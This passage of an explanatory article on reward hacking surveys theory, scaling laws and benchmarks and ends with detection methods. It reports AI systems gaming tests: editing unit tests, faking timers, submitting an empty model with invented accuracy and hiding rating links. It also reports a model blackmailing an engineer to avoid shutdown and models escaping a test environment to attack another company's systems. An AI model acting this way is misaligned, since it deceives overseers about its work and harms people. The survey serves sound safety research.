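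Stopping there misses the best note, which has a target value of 6. But suppose the engineers know only that the target lies within 36.9° of the proxy and has the same total strength ‖*R*‖. The note at (2, 1) guarantees a target value of at least 4, more than any other note guarantees.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents a fall for every target within the angle, and it prevented every fall in their tests. But it also stops training when continuing would have helped. If the true target were 5*x* + 4*y*, only 12.1° from the proxy, the slide would raise it from 14 to 15, but an engineer who had allowed for 36.9° would stop at 14. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

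The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the engineers allowed for, the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive expert judgements of the target, or from how the proxy was learned. Calculating the frequencies η for a large model also takes a lot of computing power.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

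In the note example, training drove legibility to zero even though the proxy gave it some weight. A quality that the score omits is even less protected. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model that Neth used, in which fully maximising a proxy drives every quality it omits to its minimum.

The result assumes that people want more of every quality and that every quality uses some of a shared resource. It does not depend on which algorithm does the optimising.

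Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its owners care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy counts only those two.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being (invented values), for a total value of 16, and no quality can go below zero. At this point, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only about a seventh as much, so the total rises. It peaks at 20, when all four qualities reach 5. If the system continues, the proxy still rises, but each gain in revenue or engagement is now smaller than the loss in diversity or well-being. At the end, revenue and engagement are 7.07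 each, the other two are zero, and the total is 14.1, which is less than at the start. The limit here is a smooth curve, so the path bends gradually.

The loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. One condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if total value and total resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the qualities, each quality adds less and less value per unit of resource, and the resources needed to increase a quality further never fall close to zero. The other condition is that at least one omitted quality can get bad enough to produce a loss of that size.

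Robotica's notes illustrate the second condition. Suppose legibility can fall as low as −*b*, where a negative number means a note so confusing that it annoys the customer. Training then ends with a resemblance of 3 + *b* and a legibility of −*b*, and the target is 3 − *b*. The final note is still better than a blank card if *b* is 1, but much worse if *b* is 10, even though the proxy is higher than ever.

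Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine must leave the omitted qualities unchanged, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to enforce when the list of qualities is long and partly unknown. People can also revise the proxy as conditions change, so that it always counts the qualities that bring in the most value per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, they would stop rewarding revenue and engagement once those passed 5. Revising the proxy works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people make revisions. If the machine could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of one quality for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

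### Is any imperfect proxy completely safe?

In these examples, the proxy and the target diverged because of particular weights and limits, but the problem is more general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is almost always impossible to find a simplified proxy that never misleads. The paper calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the target.

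The theorem applies whenever the set of available policies includes a region where a policy can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy and a target are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

From any note inside the triangle of notes, half of the possible directions for a small change raise the proxy, and half lower the target. Some directions do both unless the proxy and target point in exactly the same direction or one of them is constant. Here the angle between them is 36.9°, so directions that do both cover 36.9° out of 360°, or about 10% of the total. A better proxy makes this share smaller.

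Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning those within any fixed margin of the highest possible proxy reward. It also applies to policies that act almost without randomness.

The result changes if the system has only a finite list of policies. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, this second proxy becomes hackable too, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else (0.5 from both proxy and owner) above cleaning only the kitchen (0 from the proxy, 1 from the owner).

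Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list of policies, apart from trivial ones, has some safe proxy that differs from the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, since the claim fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. It also gives a more general proof of the impossibility theorem and extends the result to systems that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of their surroundings.

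Many researchers find this definition of safety too demanding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and looks for one that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only policies that training would never find. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest weighting each misranking by the chance that training encounters it, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

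*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. Under its assumptions, the repaired proxy and the target cannot rank those two in opposite orders. This guarantee is useful when deciding whether to release a system, but it does not rule out a fall in the target during training. Robotica's proxy would satisfy it if the reference were the blank card, since training raises the target from 0 to 3 overall, even though the target reached 4 before falling to 3.

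Results from real training support the view that the path a model takes during training matters. According to *SimHack* (2026), the same initial model starts hacking its reward at very different times depending on the training prompts, their order, the learning rate and the number of attempts per prompt. Hacking can even take longer to become dominant in a model that hacks more often before training.

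The reply that training visits few policies is weaker than it looks, because training steps are not random. A random small change to a note in the middle of the triangle has only a 10% chance of raising the proxy and lowering the target. But training goes directly to the edge, where every available step that raises the proxy lowers the target.

### The rise and fall in language models

An engineer cannot use these theorems to predict how far a real model can be optimised before its target falls. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They wanted to optimise a language model against a reward model and track what people thought of its answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters,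 which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices and used them as proxies.

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting behaviour. They set the starting gold score to zero and found that two formulas fitted the later scores well:

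$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, and α and β take different values for each method and each reward model. The α term describes the improvement, and the β term describes the damage that eventually exceeds it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* selection and *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for RL. The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and about 2.7 times the peak distance for RL.

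If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n* selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5. Since the divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, this means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Pushing the gold score back to zero would require choosing from about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit. In these experiments, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew about in proportion to the steps, and training could continue past the peak.

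The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and its prediction held when they later tried 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping earlier on the same curve and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

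Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model could learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They also note that their curves resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples. The geometric account fits the shape too, but a matching shape is weak evidence, since several mechanisms can make a curve rise and then fall.

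### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

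The 2022 experiments did not yield a simple rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues use their limit on the possible gain, described in the previous section, to recommend a KL divergence budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. When they added noise that reversed a third of the preference labels, the peak gold score still grew with the data in much the same way, though their formula fitted slightly less well.

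Another way to use new data is to collect it as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply if engineers split the same total distance into *k* rounds and trained a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, a third round adds 0.41β*d* and a fourth adds 0.29β*d*.

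Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, rather than only the newest. The shrinking gains are consistent with the logarithm, but the experiment did not hold the total distance fixed, so it does not directly test the formula.

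The same rise and fall appears when the judge is a language model that writes out a verdict, as is now common. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that a judge would prefer. A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes from Reddit, rated the results on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. In one run the rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer a story from the model at its peak about 85% of the time.

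The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. On a fixed set of stories, judges of this kind agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. Ratings then fell from their peak by an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. So a judge's accuracy on existing stories doesn't reliably predict how well it will hold up when a model trains against it. It is unclear whether the reasoning itself caused the worse results, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold judge also gave only verdicts and may have had similar preferences to the other verdict-only judges. When a different model compared stories from both groups, it preferred those from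 the verdict-only group in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even.

Not every run reached a peak and fell. With a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of the setting that keeps a model near its starting behaviour. The loosest gave the highest gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the tightest in the same data. Those runs may have ended before the decline began, or the constraint may have prevented more improvement than damage. Either way, less optimisation was not safer here, because it produced worse stories by the gold judge's standard.

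In other cases the target never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This is how a proxy at right angles to its target would behave. Monitoring for a downturn would not have caught the problem.

All these experiments except the legal one used a model's judgements in place of people's, and a gold model can miss faults that readers would notice. Raychev and colleagues found that when one of their verdict-only runs reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

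## Does the same gap appear in language models and agents?

It does, and one of the best-known early cases closely resembles Turry's card and camera. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train machines on goals that are hard to write as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes their method, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between short video clips of a system's behaviour.

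One such system was a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The target was a real grasp, and the proxy was whether a person watching the video thought the hand had grasped the object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The hand could have learned this without representing the evaluators, though OpenAI describes it as tricking them. The same is true of the arm that hid its worst letters with glare. If hovering looks the same as grasping on video, it gets about the same reward, and it is much easier because it doesn't require controlling the fingers, so trial and error would probably find it first. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

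The same method worked well when the video showed everything that mattered. Unlike a grasp, a backflip that looks right on video is nearly always real. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, but it produced a less elegant one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that, across games and simulated robots, the method needed feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

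### Ratings from ChatGPT users

People can also see an answer clearly and still reward the wrong thing in it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

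A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained the model. The target is answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and liked by users. The proxy is a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

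A change of weights can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Once their weight passes 40%, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

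The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just entered the training reward. If users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will look better in the trial. Robotica would make a similar mistake if it trained Turry on the camera's score and then used the camera to decide whether the notes were ready to sell.

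This is probably a Goodhart effect, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programming has a more precise proxy. Developers write *unit tests*, short checks that a program gives the expected output for particular inputs, and a coding agent's score is often the share of tests that pass. The target is a program that works as described. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that in one case OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the function that measured time, so the scoring program received false times.

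Such tricks are usually hard to tell from honest solutions without reading the code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passes must therefore have taken a shortcut.

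Researchers added contradictory tests beside the correct ones in 349 tasks from real software projects. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. When the researchers instead altered a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76%. But it passed only 2.9% of 103 self-contained programming puzzles altered the same way.

Some shortcuts were ingenious. One pair of tests required the same error code to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrote a kind of object that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a program count how often a test had called it and give a different answer on the second call. The Claude models mostly just edited the tests, despite the instruction not to.

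A high cheating rate on this benchmark doesn't always mean that an agent ignored what people wanted. On the puzzles, GPT-5's rate reached 92% under looser instructions but fell to 1% under the strict ones. One of the looser versions told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so an agent could reasonably have taken the tests as a correction to the description. The rates of about half on the larger tasks are harder to excuse because they come from the strict instructions. Even there, agents had to keep submitting code after each failure. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

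### Shortcuts that an agent could ignore

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents take a shortcut when honest work would also earn a decent score, which ImpossibleBench can't show. The researchers asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table of data, and the agents could see their score on a public test set. The researchers also scored the final models on a hidden set in which the shortcut did not work.

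In one task, many rows of the table come from the same source, such as one user or one device. The value to be predicted is

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

where *x* is the list of recorded features, β is the list of their weights and *b<sub>e</sub>* is an offset for source *e* that has nothing to do with the features. Suppose the table records delivery times and one courier is always 12 minutes slow. An honest model learns how distance and traffic affect delivery times. An agent can get a much better public score by looking up each courier's past average, which already includes the 12 minutes. The hidden set contains only new couriers, so there is nothing to look up.

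A second task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can do better than 50%. Half of the runs used a prompt that only asked for a good score. The other half added a rule against several kinds of shortcut, including overlapping sources and duplicates. Two language models then judged whether each final solution was reward hacking, with these results:

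| Agent | No rule | Rule against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline figure, 57.1%, averages both conditions, but the right-hand column is better evidence of gaming. Without the rule, the agents' stated objective was the public score, and looking up a courier's average is good practice if the same couriers will make next month's deliveries. With the rule, that excuse no longer applies, and the rate was still above half.

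Most of the gains did not carry over to the hidden set. In the two tasks with a real pattern to find, solutions that the judges had called hacking had a typical prediction error about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one. For the other solutions, it was 0.01 higher. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this contrast partly reflects how they decided. In the coin-flip task, they found hacking in only 16% of runs. Agents often read the test labels there, but the judges did not count this as hacking if the final solution did not use them.

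Unlike the robot hand, these agents left a written record. Another language model searched it for signs that an agent had recognised the problem, such as naming the shortcut, and found them in at least 88% of the hacked runs for each of the seven agents except Kimi K2.5. But an agent can recognise a shortcut without regarding it as cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs.

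*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports much lower rates for 13 models on longer jobs such as searching logs and preparing data, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one job, an agent had to prepare data, train a prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and found that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. A second check caught this by recalculating the results on hidden data.

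Agents in Thaman's study were told to complete a task, while those in BaitBench were told to keep raising a score until their time ran out. The instructions may partly explain why the cheating rates differ, but the tasks and models differ too, so neither figure is a general rate of cheating.

Models can also game scores outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no code. In one, a model working in customer service must end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Its employer wants honest ratings, but the model can raise its average by leaving out the link when a customer is rude. The researchers measured how much more often it did this with rude customers than with friendly ones, so that accidental omissions would cancel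 out. In another, a model that is short of its sales quota can reach it by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

### How training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere

These benchmarks don't train the models they test, so the models must have picked up the habit earlier. To find out where, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by improving its reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The second model gamed the tests more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average relative increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

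Training could have raised the rate by rewarding shortcuts or by making the models better at finding them. Before the extra training, some models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. Thaman found a similar difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained from that base by reinforcement learning alone. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

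OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward signal. The signal was used in training to encourage the style of "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT used to offer that was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. In 76% of the sets of training tasks that OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures than to other answers to the same problem.

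The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, although the reward applied only to answers with the prompt. OpenAI thinks some goblin-filled answers then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. Users' complaints and a researcher's curiosity led to the discovery. By the time the company found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

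The rewarded goblins are a mild case of score gaming, since mentioning a creature is an easy way to sound playful. The goblins in everyday answers, which earned no reward, are a failure of *generalisation*, which is how a system applies what it learned to situations it was not trained on.

More serious habits can spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in programming exercises, which is a form of reward hacking. Other behaviour generalised from the cheating. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from MIRI, the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

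### When no score rewarded the bad behaviour

A model can also behave badly without having learned to game anything. In tests using fictional ethical dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether some training reward had encouraged this and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They think it fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the story called the AI by another name.

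A Goodhart effect appeared when the researchers tried to fix the problem. They wanted the model to behave well in general, and their proxy was its rate of misbehaviour in three test dilemmas, which was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI does the right thing, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the stories also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

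Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. When the training material resembled the test, a low test score was a poor measure of behaviour in other situations.

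The test covered only part of the behaviour it was meant to measure, as with the networks that recognised Omniglot characters but couldn't draw them. The model did refuse to blackmail anyone, and without deception, but the test was no longer a representative sample of its behaviour. The contractors in Texarkana created much the same problem when they taught pupils the answers to the final exam.

Kutasov and colleagues got a better result by training on conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on them matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also scored best on overall misbehaviour in an older version of the audits. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without it, the rate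 on the test was 19%.

These results support teaching reasons, but they don't show that reasons alone made the improvement carry over. On the test itself, the stories with reasons worked much better than the stories without them. The advice conversations contained more reasoning than the first set of stories, but they also put the model in a different situation, which may have mattered just as much for the audits. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards when its training encourages hacking.

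### Do more capable models do it more?

The evidence is mixed, as Rogero acknowledges, though he argues in his survey that the problem is serious. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The software company Cursor also found more cheating among stronger models, except in the GPT family. SpecBench, a set of long programming jobs, found less reward hacking in more capable models. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run through the same system.

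Part of the disagreement may arise because the rate of gaming combines how often an agent finds a working shortcut with how often it uses the ones it finds. Suppose an older model finds one in 30% of its runs and uses it in 80% of those, for a rate of 24%. A newer model finds one in 90% of its runs but uses it in only 40% of those, for a rate of 36%. The newer model looks worse, although it is less likely to use a shortcut it has found. Kimi K2.5's low rate in BaitBench may be partly due to finding fewer shortcuts. More than half of its runs recorded no experiments, and in the remaining runs its rate was 47%, close to GPT-5.4's.

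Capability also makes honest work easier, which should make hacking less likely. In BaitBench, hacking fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the real pattern easier to find. Thaman reports that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks show more of them on harder versions. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The findings are compatible because ImpossibleBench tasks can't be solved honestly, so added difficulty can only make cheating harder.

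More reasoning does not reliably reduce test gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much six models reasoned before acting, and all six gamed the tests more at the high setting than at the low one, though the difference was within the margin of error for three. The two Claude models gamed the tests the most, or close to it, with no reasoning.

Developers' training choices can outweigh any trend. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, *Reward Hacking*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told them not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. The newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction. These are still high rates for problems where the right answer is to say the task can't be done.

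The shortcuts have become more elaborate, whether or not they have become more frequent. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get better results on their tests. They had spent more than two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company closed the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system. These incidents don't establish how often models game their scores, but they do show that a model that does so less often can still do more damage when it does.

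## How can the gap be detected and narrowed?

OpenAI discovered what its models were doing because of a crash. Robotica would have to look for the problem, because a handwriting machine could game its similarity score without causing a crash, and the score would rise just as it does when the writing improves.

### Checking a handwriting machine

A good start is to keep at least one measure out of training. Robotica could train on the similarity score and have a text recogniser read a fresh batch of notes every week. If similarity rises while the recogniser makes more mistakes, the arm is probably raising its score in the wrong way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an image generator, training it on different rewards and tracking eight scores. Rewarding attractive pictures made the generator worse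 at following the request, and rewarding the presence of requested objects made the pictures less attractive.

Looking at the images revealed other faults, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one flawed, and tested whether existing scores rated the clean one higher. HPS, a score trained on people's preferences, did so in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The Aesthetic Score rated the flawed image higher in 118. ImageReward did best, with 133 right, 62 wrong and 7 ties. An engineer who relied on these scores alone could have missed the extra limbs, even if they had kept the scores out of training.

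A measure also stops being independent once engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose Robotica has 20 equally good versions of the arm's software and measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The version that scores highest will be overrated by about 3.7 points on average. Robotica can still choose that way, but it needs fresh notes to measure how good the chosen version is.

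Readers' judgements are closer to the target, provided the readers don't know which version wrote each card. Robotica could show each reader two cards in random order, one from the new version and one from the old, and ask separately which is easier to read and which looks more like the samples. This takes more comparisons than people tend to expect. A split of 60% to 40% is at the edge of what chance could explain with 100 comparisons, but would be convincing with 400.

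The test should include words and writers that Robotica set aside before training. New words would show whether the arm had only memorised its practice sentence, and samples from an unfamiliar writer would show whether it can match a new style.

Finally, someone should look at the notes with the highest scores. If Robotica had 10,000 notes on file, about ten would be smears like those that the camera scored highly in the earlier example. A small random sample would probably miss them, but they would be at the top of a list sorted by score.

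Reading a model's outputs can also explain why its accuracy fell. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, here the same model, would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The researchers read the solutions and found empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or the final answer repeated over and over.

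### Stopping early

Suppose that Robotica runs these checks on four successive versions and gets the following (invented) results.

| Version | Similarity score | Readers who prefer it to the untrained arm | Characters misread in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 58% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 71% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 74% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 66% | 11% |

Robotica would have no reason to stop if it looked only at the similarity score, but the other columns are a reason to go back to version 3. The fall in the percentage of readers from 74% to 66% could easily be chance if each figure comes from 100 comparisons, but probably isn't if each comes from 400. The recogniser's errors nearly doubled at the same time, which makes a real decline more likely.

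*EvalStop* (2026) automates this decision for companies that run many training jobs. It stops a job when its scores on separate evaluations fall. In a simulation with both healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. It also cut wasted computing by 22% when most of the jobs used human-feedback training. Simpler rules, such as stopping every run at a fixed point, either flagged far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many hacking runs. The researchers have not yet tested it on records of real training, where evaluation scores may be noisier.

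*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model did better than one trained with a standard KL penalty, perhaps because the penalty had restricted useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The same approach works for best-of-*n* selection, where it means capping *n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, there is a threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward, and offers a method for finding that threshold.

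Stopping training early does not fix the faulty score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* makes this point about its mathematics model, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes it about image generators. If Robotica resumed training version 3 on the same similarity score, it would presumably get version 4 again. Early stopping also finds only the best version produced during training, and that version's notes can be much worse than the best possible note, as in the earlier example of resemblance and legibility.

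### A KL penalty on the suspicious tenth

A KL penalty can fail when scores have a heavy tail. That problem doesn't arise when training an image generator to write, because a text recogniser's reward never exceeds 1. The more immediate drawback is that the penalty applies to every change, including improvements.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to penalise only the images whose scores looked undeserved. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a text recogniser's reward and used two other scores, Aesthetic and ImageReward, as a check. For each image, they calculated the share of other images in the batch that it beat on the text reward, and subtracted its average share on the two checking scores:

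$$U = w_{\text{text}}-\frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}}{2}$$

An image has a *U* of 0.60 if it beats 95% of the batch on the text score but only 30% and 40% on the other two. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest *U*.

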